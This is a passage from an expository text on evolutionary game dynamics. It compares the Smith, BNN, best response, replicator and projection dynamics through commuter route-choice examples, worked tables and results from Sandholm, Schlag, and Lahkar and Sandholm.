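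Zusai (2018), in *Gains in evolutionary dynamics*, offers switching costs as a reason why the probability of switching should be proportional to the gain. A revising agent faces a random cost of changing strategy and switches only if the gain exceeds it. The probability of switching for a gain $d$ is then the probability that the cost is below $d$. If costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, this probability is proportional to $d$ up to that maximum, which is about 67 minutes in the example. On this reading, a driver who declines a 15-minute saving isn't making a mistake, because the trouble of changing routes on that occasion outweighed the 15 minutes.

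The driver needs to know two travel times and the list of routes. Kara and Martins (2021), in *Pairwise Comparison Evolutionary Dynamics with Strategy-Dependent Revision Rates*, note that agents who follow rules of this type need no information about other agents' choices or about what determines the payoffs. A driver can therefore follow Smith's rule without knowing that 60 per cent of commuters use route 1, or that the average drive lasts 32.3 minutes. But the driver must already know that a route exists, whereas someone who imitates colleagues can learn of it by meeting a person who drives it.

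The two travel times must also be right, and Smith and Watling see this as a limitation of the 1984 model, since real drivers misjudge costs. In their revised version, the cost difference $c_i - c_j$ becomes

$$c_i - c_j + \theta \ln\frac{x_i}{x_j},$$

where $\theta$ measures the size of the errors. At $\theta = 0$ this is the original model. With errors, drivers keep moving from the busier to the quieter of two equally fast routes, because people who misjudge the routes at random would end up evenly split between them. Population shares have thus entered the equation, but Smith and Watling do not suppose that any driver observes them. The extra term describes the adjustment of the population as a whole.

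### The sign and the size of the gain

Smith's rule belongs to a wider family. Sandholm (2010), in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics*, defines pairwise comparison dynamics by switch rates of the form

$$\rho_{ij} = \varphi_{ij}(F_j - F_i),$$

where each function $\varphi_{ij}$ is Lipschitz continuous and is positive exactly when strategy $j$ pays more than strategy $i$. The Smith dynamic has $\varphi_{ij}(d) = [d]_+$.

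Some of its properties depend only on the sign of the payoff difference, so the whole family shares them. The best strategy never loses users, and the worst never gains any. Growth also correlates positively with payoffs, because

$$\sum_i F_i\,\dot{x}_i = \sum_{i,j} x_i\,\rho_{ij}\,(F_j - F_i) \ge 0.$$

Every term on the right is nonnegative because agents switch only when $F_j > F_i$, so the average payoff would never fall if payoffs stayed at their current values. The sign is also enough to make the rest points the same as the Nash equilibria.

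Whether a strategy with an intermediate payoff gains or loses users overall depends on how strongly users respond to payoff differences. In the example with shares $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and payoffs $(1, 2, 4)$, strategy 2 gains users from strategy 1 at the rate $0.6\,\varphi(1)$ and loses them to strategy 3 at the rate $0.3\,\varphi(2)$.

| Response to a gain $d > 0$ | Change in $x_1$ | Change in $x_2$ | Change in $x_3$ |
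|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ (Smith) | −2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| $d^2$ | −6 | −0.6 | 6.6 |
| $d/(1+d)$ | −0.75 | 0.1 | 0.65 |

Strategy 2 shrinks if agents respond disproportionately to large gains, and grows if their response levels off as gains increase. So an observer who knows only that commuters move to faster routes can predict that the slowest route will lose drivers and the fastest will gain them, but not what will happen to the middle route.

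The effect of rescaling payoffs depends on the response function too. Doubling all payoffs doubles the speed of the Smith dynamic and quadruples the speed under the response $d^2$, but doesn't change the direction of motion in either case. Under $d/(1+d)$ the direction changes as well, because the response to large gains is nearly flat.

Some sensible-looking rules fall outside the family. Suppose that changing routes is always at least as much trouble for a driver as five extra minutes of travel. No driver then switches to save less than five minutes, so drivers can stop switching while travel times on the routes in use still differ by up to five minutes.

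Smith's rule is also impartial. Sandholm uses this term for pairwise comparison dynamics in which the response to a given gain may depend on the target strategy but not on the current one. Kara and Martins give an example that is not impartial, in which each firm reconsiders its supplier of a machine part when the part breaks. Customers of an unreliable supplier therefore reconsider more often than other firms, even when they have the same amount to gain from switching. Game theorists have extended Smith's convergence result to impartial pairwise comparison dynamics in general. The result therefore doesn't depend on proportionality, but their proof needs impartiality as well as the sign of the payoff difference. Kara and Martins look for conditions on the revision rates under which the dynamic still converges without impartiality.

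### Comparing with the average or choosing the best

Two other well-known dynamics also let agents move to strategies that nobody else is using. Brown and von Neumann introduced one in 1950 for symmetric zero-sum games, and Nash used a discrete-time version of it to prove that equilibria exist. In the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamic, a revising agent compares a randomly chosen strategy with the average payoff in the population:

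$$\rho_{ij} = \Big[F_j - \sum_k x_kF_k\Big]_+ .$$

The other is the best response dynamic, which Gilboa and Matsui proposed in 1991. Its agents revise at rate one and always move to the strategy with the highest payoff. Under both rules, the switch rate does not depend on the agent's current strategy.

The same example separates the three. The average payoff is 1.6, so strategy 2 is 0.4 above average and strategy 3 is 2.4 above.

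| | Smith | BNN | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for an agent moving from 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Rate for an agent moving from 1 to 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Rate for an agent moving from 2 to 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Rate for an agent moving from 3 to 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Change in $x_2$ | 0 | −0.44 | −0.3 |

Under the Smith dynamic, users of strategy 1 switch to strategy 2 because its payoff is higher than theirs. Under the best response dynamic, nobody switches to strategy 2, because strategy 3 has an even higher payoff. Under the BNN dynamic, users of both other strategies switch to strategy 2, and those who leave strategy 3 give up a payoff of 4 for a payoff of 2, because the rule doesn't depend on their current payoff. If more of the population used strategy 3 and the average payoff rose above 2, nobody would switch to strategy 2 under the BNN dynamic, but users of strategy 1 still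 would under the Smith dynamic.

Zusai's switching costs help to explain how Smith's rule differs from best response. A best responder can choose any alternative and has no switching cost, while an agent following Smith's rule has one randomly chosen alternative and a random switching cost. The BNN dynamic fits the same framework only if the agent's status quo is redefined as the average payoff, which is what an agent could expect after copying a random member of the population. Agents then behave as if they had already given up their own strategy.

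*Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2018) notes that best responders switch with probability one however small the gain. A slight change in payoffs can therefore redirect all of them at once, whereas flows under the Smith dynamic change gradually. Finding the best strategy also requires knowing all the payoffs exactly. Sandholm finds it "somewhat incongruous" to assume that agents who revise only occasionally, and without looking ahead, do so optimally.

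### Payoffs of strategies that nobody uses

An agent following Smith's rule may draw a strategy that nobody uses and must then know its payoff. In *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (2025), a recent economic application, agents compare their payoffs with those of other strategies, "used or not". The payoff $F_j(x)$ is mathematically defined even when $x_j = 0$. But if people learn payoffs from experience or from each other, nobody can tell them about an unused strategy.

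In route choice, drivers can find out the payoff of a route that nobody uses, such as route 3 at the equilibrium of the commuting example. They can estimate the time on an empty road from its length and speed limit. If the route shares some links with other routes, the drivers on those links know part of its travel time. Anyone can also try the route. One driver among 10,000 lengthens the drive on route 3 from 40 minutes to 40.001, so the trial reveals almost exactly the payoff in the model. The trial also makes that driver ten minutes late, which the model leaves out.

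This reply is much weaker when payoffs come from random matching, because a player who tries a strategy once then sees the result of one match, not the average payoff. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors example with half the population on Rock, Paper earns 1/4 on average and Scissors −1/4, so a Paper player with exact information never switches to Scissors. But a Paper player who tries Scissors once has a one-in-four chance of meeting Paper and winning 1, which looks like a gain of 3/4. If the player responds in proportion to this apparent gain, the average rate of switching to Scissors is 3/16, even though Scissors is worse. Sandholm prefers to interpret $F_i(x)$ as a payoff that agents actually receive, as drivers do on a road, and notes that matching fits this interpretation if every agent plays once against every other. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2022) study models in which agents instead test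 strategies in actual matches and choose the one that did best.

Trials are also of little use when a payoff takes a long time to appear. In Kara and Martins's example, a firm's payoff depends on the part's price and failure rate. A supplier with no customers can quote a price, but nobody has records of how long its parts last, and a single buyer might need years to find out.

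## The replicator dynamic: imitating other agents

The replicator dynamic began as a model of reproduction in which no individual ever changes strategy. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, considered organisms that keep one strategy all their lives and pass it on to their offspring. Let $N_i$ be the number of individuals using strategy $i$, and let the payoff $F_i$ be the rate at which each of them adds new individuals, births minus deaths. Then $\dot N_i = F_iN_i$, and the whole population grows at the average rate $\bar F = \sum_j x_jF_j$. The percentage growth rate of a share is the difference between the two:

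$$\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i} = F_i - \bar F .$$

With the shares $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and payoffs $(1, 2, 4)$ used earlier, the average payoff is 1.6. The users of strategy 1 multiply at rate 1, but the population multiplies at rate 1.6, so their share shrinks at a rate of 60 per cent. The shares of strategies 2 and 3 grow at rates of 40 and 240 per cent respectively.

Taylor and Jonker chose exponential growth as the simplest hypothesis. They mentioned that individuals might instead switch to strategies that are doing well, but they derived their equation only from reproduction. Commuters' route choices don't spread by reproduction, so applying the equation to them needs a different justification.

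### Meeting a user of another strategy

In the economic interpretation, the share $x_j$ is the probability that a randomly chosen colleague uses route $j$. When a driver's clock rings, the driver asks such a colleague about the drive to work. Nobody has to know the shares, because choosing a colleague at random already selects each route in proportion to its share. In the 60–30–10 state, a driver on route 1 hears about route 2 three times as often as about route 3, whereas under Smith's rule the same driver would consider both equally often. Imitation also suits payoffs that take years to appear, such as the reliability of a supplier's parts, since a firm can ask another that has already used them.

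Rules of this kind have the form $\rho_{ij} = x_jr_{ij}$, where $r_{ij}$ is the rate at which a user of $i$ copies a user of $j$ after meeting one. Putting this into the mean dynamic gives

$$\dot x_i = x_i\sum_j x_j\,(r_{ji} - r_{ij}).$$

Only the difference between the two copying rates matters. The replicator dynamic follows whenever $r_{ji} - r_{ij} = F_i - F_j$ for every pair of strategies, and many rules meet this condition.

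The earlier derivation uses the rule $r_{ij} = [F_j - F_i]_+$, which is Helbing and Schlag's pairwise proportional imitation. In *A Mathematical Model for Behavioral Changes by Pair Interactions*, Helbing distinguishes three ways a meeting can change behaviour. People may imitate each other, avoid a behaviour because the other person shares it, or compromise on a new one. He obtains the game equations as a special case of imitation.

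When dissatisfaction drives imitation, the copying rate is $r_{ij} = K - F_i$, where the constant $K$ is at least as large as every payoff. Sandholm and colleagues attribute this rule to Björnerstedt and Weibull (1996), in *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation*. $K$ cancels from the net flow between any two strategies, which leaves the replicator equation.

Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, describes such agents as adopting the strategy of the first person they meet in the street. Payoffs affect only how often they look for a new strategy. One way to get the linear rate is to give each revising agent a random aspiration level, spread evenly up to $K$. The lower the agent's payoff, the more likely it is to fall short of the aspiration.

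Imitation of success, which Hofbauer described in 1995, uses the payoff of the person met instead. The rate is $r_{ij} = F_j + K$, with $K$ large enough to keep it from being negative, and

$$\dot x_i = x_i\sum_j x_j(F_i + K) - x_i\sum_j x_j(F_j + K) = x_i(F_i + K) - x_i(\bar F + K) = x_i(F_i - \bar F).$$

| Protocol | Switch rate $\rho_{ij}$ | Payoffs the agent must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise proportional imitation | $x_j[F_j - F_i]_+$ | Its own and that of the person met |
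| Imitation driven by dissatisfaction | $x_j(K - F_i)$ | Its own |
| Imitation of success | $x_j(F_j + K)$ | That of the person met |

A dissatisfied driver can therefore adopt a colleague's route without asking how long it takes. A driver who imitates success needs to ask, but can ignore how long their own route takes. Either driver may switch to a slower route, which never happens under pairwise proportional imitation if the reported times are correct.

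### Different switches, same net change

Lahkar and Sandholm add a fourth protocol, in which only agents who earn less than the average reconsider. They do so at a rate equal to their shortfall. Each then meets people at random until it copies someone, and it copies only people who earn more than the average, with a probability proportional to the excess. The switch rate is

$$\rho_{ij} = [\bar F - F_i]_+ \;\frac{x_j[F_j - \bar F]_+}{\sum_k x_k[F_k - \bar F]_+}.$$

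A strategy with a below-average payoff gains no users and loses them at the rate $x_i(\bar F - F_i)$, as the replicator equation requires. The users who leave switch to strategies with above-average payoffs, in proportion to $x_j(F_j - \bar F)$. Deviations from the average payoff, weighted by population share, sum to zero, so the total outflow equals the sum of these terms, and each above-average strategy gains users at exactly the rate $x_j(F_j - \bar F)$.

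The four protocols produce very different flows in the example. It uses $K = 4$ for dissatisfaction, the smallest value that works for these payoffs, and $K = 0$ for success.

| Flow | Pairwise | Dissatisfaction | Success | Below average copies above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
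| 2 to 3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| All switches | 0.42 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| Change in $x$ | (−0.36, 0.12, 0.24) | (−0.36, 0.12, 0.24) | (−0.36, 0.12, 0.24) | (−0.36, 0.12, 0.24) |

Lahkar and Sandholm's protocol produces the same net change with the fewest possible switches, because each strategy either only gains or only loses users. But its agents must know the average payoff in the population. Users of strategy 2 also don't switch, because their payoff is above the average, even though strategy 3's payoff is twice as high.

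The constant $K$ does not affect the equation, but it strongly affects how much agents switch. Raising $K$ by one unit in the dissatisfaction rule adds 0.54 to the total flow, and the extra switches all cancel out.

The difference persists at equilibrium. When commuters are split evenly between two routes and both drives last 30 minutes, nobody switches under pairwise proportional imitation. Suppose instead that dissatisfied drivers copy a colleague at a rate of 0.01 per month for each minute of their own drive, which corresponds to $K = 0$ because payoffs are negative travel times. Half of the colleagues they meet use the other route, so each driver switches at a rate of $0.01 \times 30 \times 0.5 = 0.15$ per month. The number of drivers on each route stays constant, although 15 per cent of drivers change routes every month.

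### Schlag's case for copying in proportion to the gain

Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, determines whether individuals who know very little have a reason to prefer one of the several imitation rules that lead to the same equation. In his decision problem, the members of a finite population repeatedly choose among a fixed set of actions. Each action yields a random payoff from an unknown distribution, and all payoffs lie between known bounds $\alpha$ and $\omega$. After each round, every individual sees the action and payoff of one other person. Individuals forget earlier rounds, so their next choice can depend only on their own latest action and payoff and those of the person they observed. They must also use the same rule in every such problem, so they cannot rely on prior beliefs about which actions are good.

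Schlag calls a rule improving if it never lowers an individual's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the payoff distributions are and whatever the others are doing. The individual calculates this expectation as if it had just replaced a randomly chosen member of the population. A rule is therefore improving exactly when the population's average payoff is never expected to fall if everyone uses the rule.

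Improving rules involve only imitation. An agent can't rule out that its own action and the one it observes have the same payoff distribution, while every other action always yields $\alpha$. In that case, switching to an action it hasn't seen would make it worse off.

The criterion also restricts how strongly agents may respond to payoffs. Take a user of action 1 and a user of action 2 who observe each other, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the expected payoffs. The expected change in their combined payoff is

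$$(\pi_2 - \pi_1)\,\big(P(1 \to 2) - P(2 \to 1)\big),$$

where $P(1 \to 2)$ is the probability that the user of action 1 switches. To avoid a loss, the user of the worse action must be at least as likely to switch as the other. But the two people see only the payoffs $y_1$ and $y_2$ that they happened to receive. If the difference between their switching probabilities is $\sigma(y_2 - y_1)$ for some constant $\sigma \ge 0$, its expected value is $\sigma(\pi_2 - \pi_1)$, and the expected change is $\sigma(\pi_2 - \pi_1)^2$, which cannot be negative. Schlag proves that only linear differences of this kind work for all payoff distributions.

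The rule "copy anyone who did better" works when luck affects all actions in the same way, but otherwise it can spread the worse action. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 10, action 1 always pays 2, and action 2 pays 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Action 2 has the higher expected payoff, 4, but its users do worse than users of action 1 in 60 per cent of comparisons.

| Rule | Chance that a user of 1 copies 2 | Chance that a user of 2 copies 1 | Difference |
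|---|---|---|---|
| Copy anyone who did better | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Pairwise proportional imitation | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Imitation driven by dissatisfaction | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Imitation of success | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In a very large population with random meetings, copying anyone who did better would eventually lead everyone to choose the worse action. Under the proportional rule, a large gain counts for more than a small loss, so the occasional payoff of 10 makes up for the frequent zeros.

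A larger $\sigma$ means faster improvement. Since a probability can't exceed one and payoffs can differ by as much as $\omega - \alpha$, $\sigma$ can be at most $1/(\omega - \alpha)$. For commuters whose drives can last between 10 and 50 minutes, this maximum gives a 20 per cent chance of copying a colleague whose drive was eight minutes shorter.

The last three rules in the table all use this maximum, so they do equally well by Schlag's main criterion. He points out that the dissatisfaction rule needs less information. He chooses pairwise proportional imitation for other reasons. An agent using it never copies someone who did worse, and among the rules that improve fastest, it requires the least switching and produces the least variation in the next round's average payoff. His argument therefore supports the linear difference in copying rates, which leads to the replicator equation, more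 strongly than it supports any one rule. With random meetings and a large population, all three rules produce a discrete-time version of the equation.

The argument depends heavily on agents forgetting past experience. A commuter who remembers a month of drives can average out the lucky mornings and has less reason to respond cautiously to a single comparison. In a follow-up, *Which one should I imitate?*, Schlag lets agents use more than one observation, and the best rule is a variant of proportional imitation.

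In a game, payoffs change as people switch. Schlag extends his result to games between two populations by asking whether a rule improves payoffs while the other population's behaviour stays fixed. A rule that meets this condition doesn't necessarily make people better off over time. In a Prisoner's Dilemma within a single population, defectors always earn more than cooperators, so proportional imitation spreads defection and can reduce everyone's payoff.

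### Imitation that leads to other equations

Imitation produces the replicator equation when people meet users of a strategy in proportion to its popularity and the difference between copying rates is linear in payoffs. If either condition fails, people may still be imitating each other, but the population generally follows a different equation.

| Imitation rule | Change in $x$ in the example |
|---|---|
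| Any of the four replicator protocols | (−0.36, 0.12, 0.24) |
| Copy anyone who earns more, at rate 1 | (−0.24, 0.15, 0.09) |
| Only users of the worst strategy reconsider, and copy anyone | (−0.24, 0.18, 0.06) |
| Choose whom to copy with exponential weights on payoffs | (−0.42, −0.06, 0.49) |
| Copy a better strategy only if two people met both use it | (−0.072, 0.048, 0.024) |

When agents respond equally to all gains, strategy 2 grows faster than strategy 3 in absolute terms, because agents meet its users more often and the larger gain from strategy 3 no longer counts for more. Exponential weights have the opposite effect. Under this rule, an agent copies a user of strategy $j$ with probability

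$$\frac{x_je^{F_j/\eta}}{\sum_k x_ke^{F_k/\eta}},$$

where a smaller $\eta$ makes agents more sensitive to payoffs. The table uses $\eta = 1$. Strategy 2 now loses users despite paying more than the average, since most people who leave strategies 1 and 2 copy the few users of strategy 3.

If the weights are proportional to positive payoffs instead of exponential, the equation becomes

$$\dot x_i = \frac{x_i(F_i - \bar F)}{\bar F}.$$

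This is the Maynard Smith replicator dynamic. Weibull explains the rule as picking one unit from all the payoffs earned and copying whoever earned it. In a single population, dividing by $\bar F$ changes only the speed. But Sandholm notes that with several populations, each one's speed can change by a different factor, which may affect whether an equilibrium is stable.

A nonlinear response can also be hard to distinguish from a linear one. Weibull considers agents who observe both payoffs with random errors and copy the other person whenever that person seems to be doing better. Let $\Phi(d)$ be the probability of copying someone whose true payoff is higher by $d$. Then

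$$\dot x_i = x_i\sum_j x_j\big(\Phi(F_i - F_j) - \Phi(F_j - F_i)\big).$$

If the difference between the errors is uniformly distributed over a wide enough range, $\Phi$ is a straight line and the equation is the replicator dynamic at a different speed. For other smooth error distributions, the equation is still nearly proportional to the replicator dynamic close to a rest point where all strategies are in use, because payoff differences are small there and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance.

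The last rule in the table keeps the response proportional to the gain but changes the sampling. A driver asks two colleagues and considers route $j$ only if both use it, which happens with probability $x_j^2$. The switch rate is then $x_j^2[F_j - F_i]_+$. This favours popular strategies so much that one with a lower payoff can grow faster. At shares of 65, 34 and 1 per cent, strategy 2 grows at about 22 per cent and strategy 3 at less than 3 per cent, although strategy 3 has twice the payoff. In the family that Sandholm calls imitative dynamics, percentage growth rates always have the same order as payoffs, so his definition excludes this rule even though its agents only imitate.

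Sampling can also depend on where people are. Schlag's criterion requires only that any two people observe each other equally often. People who live around a circle and observe their nearest neighbours satisfy this, so proportional imitation is still improving for them. But the flow from strategy 1 to strategy 2 depends on how many users of the two strategies live near each other, not on the product $x_1x_2$. If all users of strategy 1 live on one side of the circle, only those near the edge of their group observe users of strategy 2 they could copy, so the population shares alone don't determine how fast strategy 1 declines.

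## The projection dynamic: leaving rare strategies quickly

The projection dynamic began as a way to model and compute adjustment under constraints, because quantities in economic models often can't be negative or must add up to a fixed total. As Cojocaru, Daniele and Nagurney recount in *Projected Dynamical Systems and Evolutionary (Time-Dependent) Variational Inequalities via Hilbert Spaces*, Dupuis and Nagurney introduced "projected dynamical systems" for such problems in the early 1990s, and Henry had studied a similar equation in 1973. Later applications include supply chains, financial markets and migration.

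In *Projected Dynamical Systems in the Formulation, Stability Analysis, and Computation*, Nagurney and Zhang (1997) applied the idea to route choice with a fixed number of travellers. The rest points of their adjustment process are exactly the traffic equilibria, and they used a step-by-step version of the process to calculate them.

### The nearest feasible motion

Suppose each strategy's share tried to change at a rate equal to its payoff. This is usually impossible, because the shares must keep summing to one. A motion $z$ is feasible at the state $x$ if its components sum to zero and $z_i \ge 0$ for every unused strategy $i$, which has no users to lose. The projection dynamic selects the feasible motion closest to the payoffs:

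$$\dot x = \text{the feasible } z \text{ that minimises } \sum_i \big(z_i - F_i(x)\big)^2 .$$

In the interior, the components of the motion need only sum to zero. Squaring penalises one large correction more than several small ones with the same total, so the motion closest to the payoffs subtracts the same amount from each. For the components to sum to zero, that amount must be the unweighted average payoff. This gives the interior equation $\dot x_i = F_i - \frac1n\sum_j F_j$, derived earlier from the weight $1/(nx_i)$. For the payoffs $(1, 2, 4)$, the projection motion is $(-4/3, -1/3, 5/3)$, and its squared distance from the payoffs is 16.3. At the shares $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, the squared distance is 18.1 for the Smith motion and 19.5 for the replicator motion.

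Nagurney and Zhang's numerical procedure, the Euler method, applies the same idea in discrete steps. In the 60–30–10 state, the three drives last 34, 26 and 41 minutes, and their unweighted average is 33.7. Suppose a route gains one percentage point per month for each minute its drive is below this average, and loses one for each minute above it. After a one-month step, route 1 has lost 0.3 percentage points, route 2 has gained 7.7 and route 3 has lost 7.3. With the new travel times, another step would leave route 3 with −3.7 per cent of the drivers. The Euler method replaces this result with the nearest population state by setting route 3 to zero and taking the 3.7 points equally from the other two routes, which leaves them with 57.8 and 42.2 per cent.

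Under the Smith dynamic with a weight of 0.01, route 3 would lose only 2.2 points in the first month. Yet transport scientists place both models in one class. *Cognitive Hierarchy in Day-to-day Network Flow Dynamics* (2024) treats both as examples of a process that Yang and Zhang described in 2009, in which traffic moves so that total travel cost would fall if yesterday's costs still applied. The first Euler step meets this condition, since it would shorten the average drive by about 1.1 minutes at the old travel times. But many other motions would also meet it, and the condition doesn't determine how fast drivers should leave a rarely used route.

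### Motion when some strategies are unused

On the boundary of the simplex, the dynamic subtracts an average over only some of the strategies. Lahkar and Sandholm give the formula

$$\dot x_i = \begin{cases} F_i - \dfrac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\displaystyle\sum_{j\in\mathcal S} F_j & \text{if } i \in \mathcal S,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The set $\mathcal S$ contains every strategy in use, together with whichever unused strategies make the average payoff over $\mathcal S$ as high as possible. To find it, one starts with the strategies in use and adds unused ones in descending order of payoff, as long as each one's payoff exceeds the current average over the set. The remaining unused strategies stay at zero.

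Suppose the shares are $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$, strategy 1 earns a payoff of 1, and strategy 2 earns a payoff of 2. The unweighted average payoff of the strategies in use is 1.5.

| Payoff of unused strategy 3 | Does it enter the average? | Amount subtracted | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 7/3 | (−4/3, −1/3, 5/3) |
| 1.8 | Yes | 1.6 | (−0.6, 0.4, 0.2) |
| 0 | No | 1.5 | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) |

When strategy 3 earns 4, the interior formula still applies. When it earns 0, the interior formula would give $(0, 1, -1)$ and remove users from strategy 3, which has none. The middle row shows that an unused strategy can gain users without being the best strategy.

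An unused strategy can also stay at zero even when its payoff is higher than that of every strategy in use. Suppose all commuters take route 1, which then takes 50 minutes, while route 2 would take 20 and route 3 would take 40. Route 2 enters the set first and brings the set's average travel time down to 35 minutes. Route 3 is slower than that, so the dynamic sends drivers only to route 2. Under the Smith dynamic, some drivers would also move to route 3 to save ten minutes.

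The velocity can jump when a strategy loses its last users. With payoffs $(1, 2, 0)$, the velocity is $(0, 1, -1)$ as long as anyone uses strategy 3, and $(-0.5, 0.5, 0)$ once nobody does. Strategy 1's share stays constant until strategy 3 is empty, then starts to shrink. The usual theorems on differential equations don't cover such jumps, so Lahkar and Sandholm allow solutions to have kinks and require them to satisfy the equation only at almost every moment. They prove that exactly one such solution starts from each state. If payoffs are Lipschitz continuous with constant $K$, the distance between two solutions grows by a factor of at most $e^{Kt}$ by time $t$, so a small error in the starting state has a limited effect over a short period.

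### Revision driven by insecurity

This geometry does not explain why individual drivers would move this way. Lahkar and Sandholm explain the movement as "revision driven by insecurity". Their agents are uncomfortable using strategies that few others use, so they reconsider such strategies more often.

The weight $1/(nx_i)$ is the simplest form of this tendency to leave rare strategies quickly. Sandholm and colleagues describe an agent who reconsiders with a probability inversely proportional to the share of its current strategy. If it does reconsider, it picks a strategy at random, regardless of popularity, and switches with a probability proportional to the gain.

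For commuters in the 60–30–10 state, with the same speed as before, a driver on route 3 changes routes at a rate of 0.73 per month and a driver on route 1 at 0.044. Payoffs account for a factor of 2.75 in this 16-fold difference, because drivers on route 3 can save 15 minutes on one route or seven on the other, while drivers on route 1 can save only eight on one. The remaining factor of six comes from route 3 having a sixth as many drivers as route 1.

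Lahkar and Sandholm also suggest how agents could behave this way without knowing any shares. Each agent draws members of the population at random until it finds someone using its own strategy, and it considers switching at a rate proportional to the number of draws. Each draw succeeds with probability $x_i$, so the expected number is

$$x_i + 2(1-x_i)x_i + 3(1-x_i)^2x_i + \cdots = \frac{1}{x_i}.$$

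A driver on route 1 needs 1.7 draws on average, and one on route 3 needs 10. The story makes the formula easier to believe, but it fits poorly with the assumption of inertia, because every agent has to draw people at every moment.

It is also odd that insecure agents ignore how popular a strategy is when deciding whether to switch to it, since people who dislike being in a minority would presumably prefer popular strategies. With shares $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and payoffs $(1, 2, 4)$, a user of strategy 2 switches to strategy 3 at a rate of 2.2, while a user of strategy 1 does so at only 1.7 despite having more to gain. Users of strategy 2 are more insecure because only 30 per cent of the population uses it, yet they move to a strategy that only 10 per cent use. The rule makes more sense if people doubt their strategy when few others use it and so check the alternatives, which they then judge only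 by payoff.

### A protocol that works on the boundary

The pairwise rule does not generate the projection dynamic when some strategies are unused. In the case where strategy 3 is unused and earns 1.8, the interior equation includes a small flow from strategy 3 to strategy 2, which earns 2. Nobody can make that switch because nobody uses strategy 3, so the pairwise rule gives $(-0.6, 0.33, 0.27)$ instead of the projection dynamic's $(-0.6, 0.4, 0.2)$.

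Lahkar and Sandholm avoid this problem by adapting the replicator protocol in which agents with below-average payoffs copy people with above-average ones. Let $\tilde F_i$ be the payoff of strategy $i$ minus the unweighted average over the set $\mathcal S$, and let $[d]_-$ be the size of $d$ when it is negative and zero otherwise. For strategies in $\mathcal S$, the switch rate is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{[\tilde F_i]_-}{x_i}\;\frac{[\tilde F_j]_+}{\sum_{k\in\mathcal S}[\tilde F_k]_+},$$

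and agents never switch to a strategy outside $\mathcal S$. If no strategy in the set is above its average, nobody switches at all. Unlike the replicator protocol, this one uses an unweighted average, makes users of rare strategies reconsider more often, and lets agents choose a new strategy directly instead of copying someone.

In the same case, the average payoff is 1.6. Strategy 1 earns 0.6 less than this, so each of its users leaves at the rate $0.6/0.7 = 0.86$. Strategies 2 and 3 earn 0.4 and 0.2 more, so two thirds of those who leave choose strategy 2 and one third choose strategy 3. The result is exactly $(-0.6, 0.4, 0.2)$. Unused strategies cause no difficulty because any unused strategy in $\mathcal S$ always earns more than the average, so it can only gain users.

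Lahkar and Sandholm prove that this protocol generates the projection dynamic at every state, but it requires much more of agents than the pairwise rule does. Agents must know the payoffs of all strategies, including unused ones, and work out which unused strategies belong in the average. Lahkar and Sandholm offer no behavioural evidence that people follow this protocol.

### Very rare strategies in a finite population

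Under either protocol, an individual's switch rate can grow without limit as their strategy becomes rare. Suppose one of 10,000 commuters is the only one on a route and could save 15 minutes on another. Under the pairwise rule, that driver would switch to it at a rate of 500 per month. The average wait would be about an hour and a half, although commuters choose a route only once each morning.

In a population of $N$ agents, the random clocks can still ring often enough to produce such rates, because every strategy in use has a share of at least $1/N$. But the required clock rate grows in proportion to $N$, so no single rate works for populations of every size.

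The high rate at which each user leaves a rare strategy has a limited effect on the population's motion, because few people use the strategy and the total flow out of it under the pairwise rule doesn't depend on their number. Suppose that no driver can switch to the faster route at a rate above 30 per month, roughly once a day. For a saving of 15 minutes, this limit matters only when fewer than about 17 of the 10,000 drivers remain on the slower route. Those last drivers would then leave at a total rate proportional to their number, as under the Smith dynamic, instead of at a constant rate that empties the route in finite time.

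The jump in the equation at the boundary is a more serious obstacle to using Kurtz's theorem. In the interior, the projection dynamic is Lipschitz continuous if payoffs are, so the approximation still holds up to any time before the solution comes close to the boundary. Once a strategy has died out, a population using the pairwise rule no longer follows the projection dynamic, no matter how large it is. With payoffs $(1, 2, 0)$ and strategy 3 empty, the projection dynamic requires users of strategy 1 to switch to strategy 2 at a total rate of 1/2, but under the pairwise rule they switch at a rate of 1/3 because the rule still divides by three strategies.

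A strategy may also keep disappearing and returning. If strategy 3 earns 1.2, the projection dynamic keeps its share at zero because 1.2 is below the other two strategies' average payoff of 1.5. Under the pairwise rule, some users of strategy 1 move to strategy 3 to gain 0.2, then quickly leave for strategy 2 to gain another 0.8. Users arrive at strategy 3 at a total rate of $0.2N/3$ and leave at a total rate of $0.8N/3$ whenever it has any users. It has users only a quarter of the time, and its share is practically zero in a large population. Strategy 1 shrinks at an average rate of 0.4, compared with 0.5 under the projection dynamic.

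Lahkar and Sandholm's protocol gives the correct expected motion in both cases, but Kurtz's theorem still doesn't cover the jump. Roth and Sandholm's extension of the theorem is more promising. Lahkar and Sandholm's existence proof already replaces the jump with a set of directions that contains all averages of nearby motions, and shows that the projection motion is the only feasible one in the set. Sandholm later wrote that the discontinuities in the dynamic and its protocols "raise doubts about its appropriateness for applications", although he found it mathematically appealing.

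### Friedman's linear dynamic

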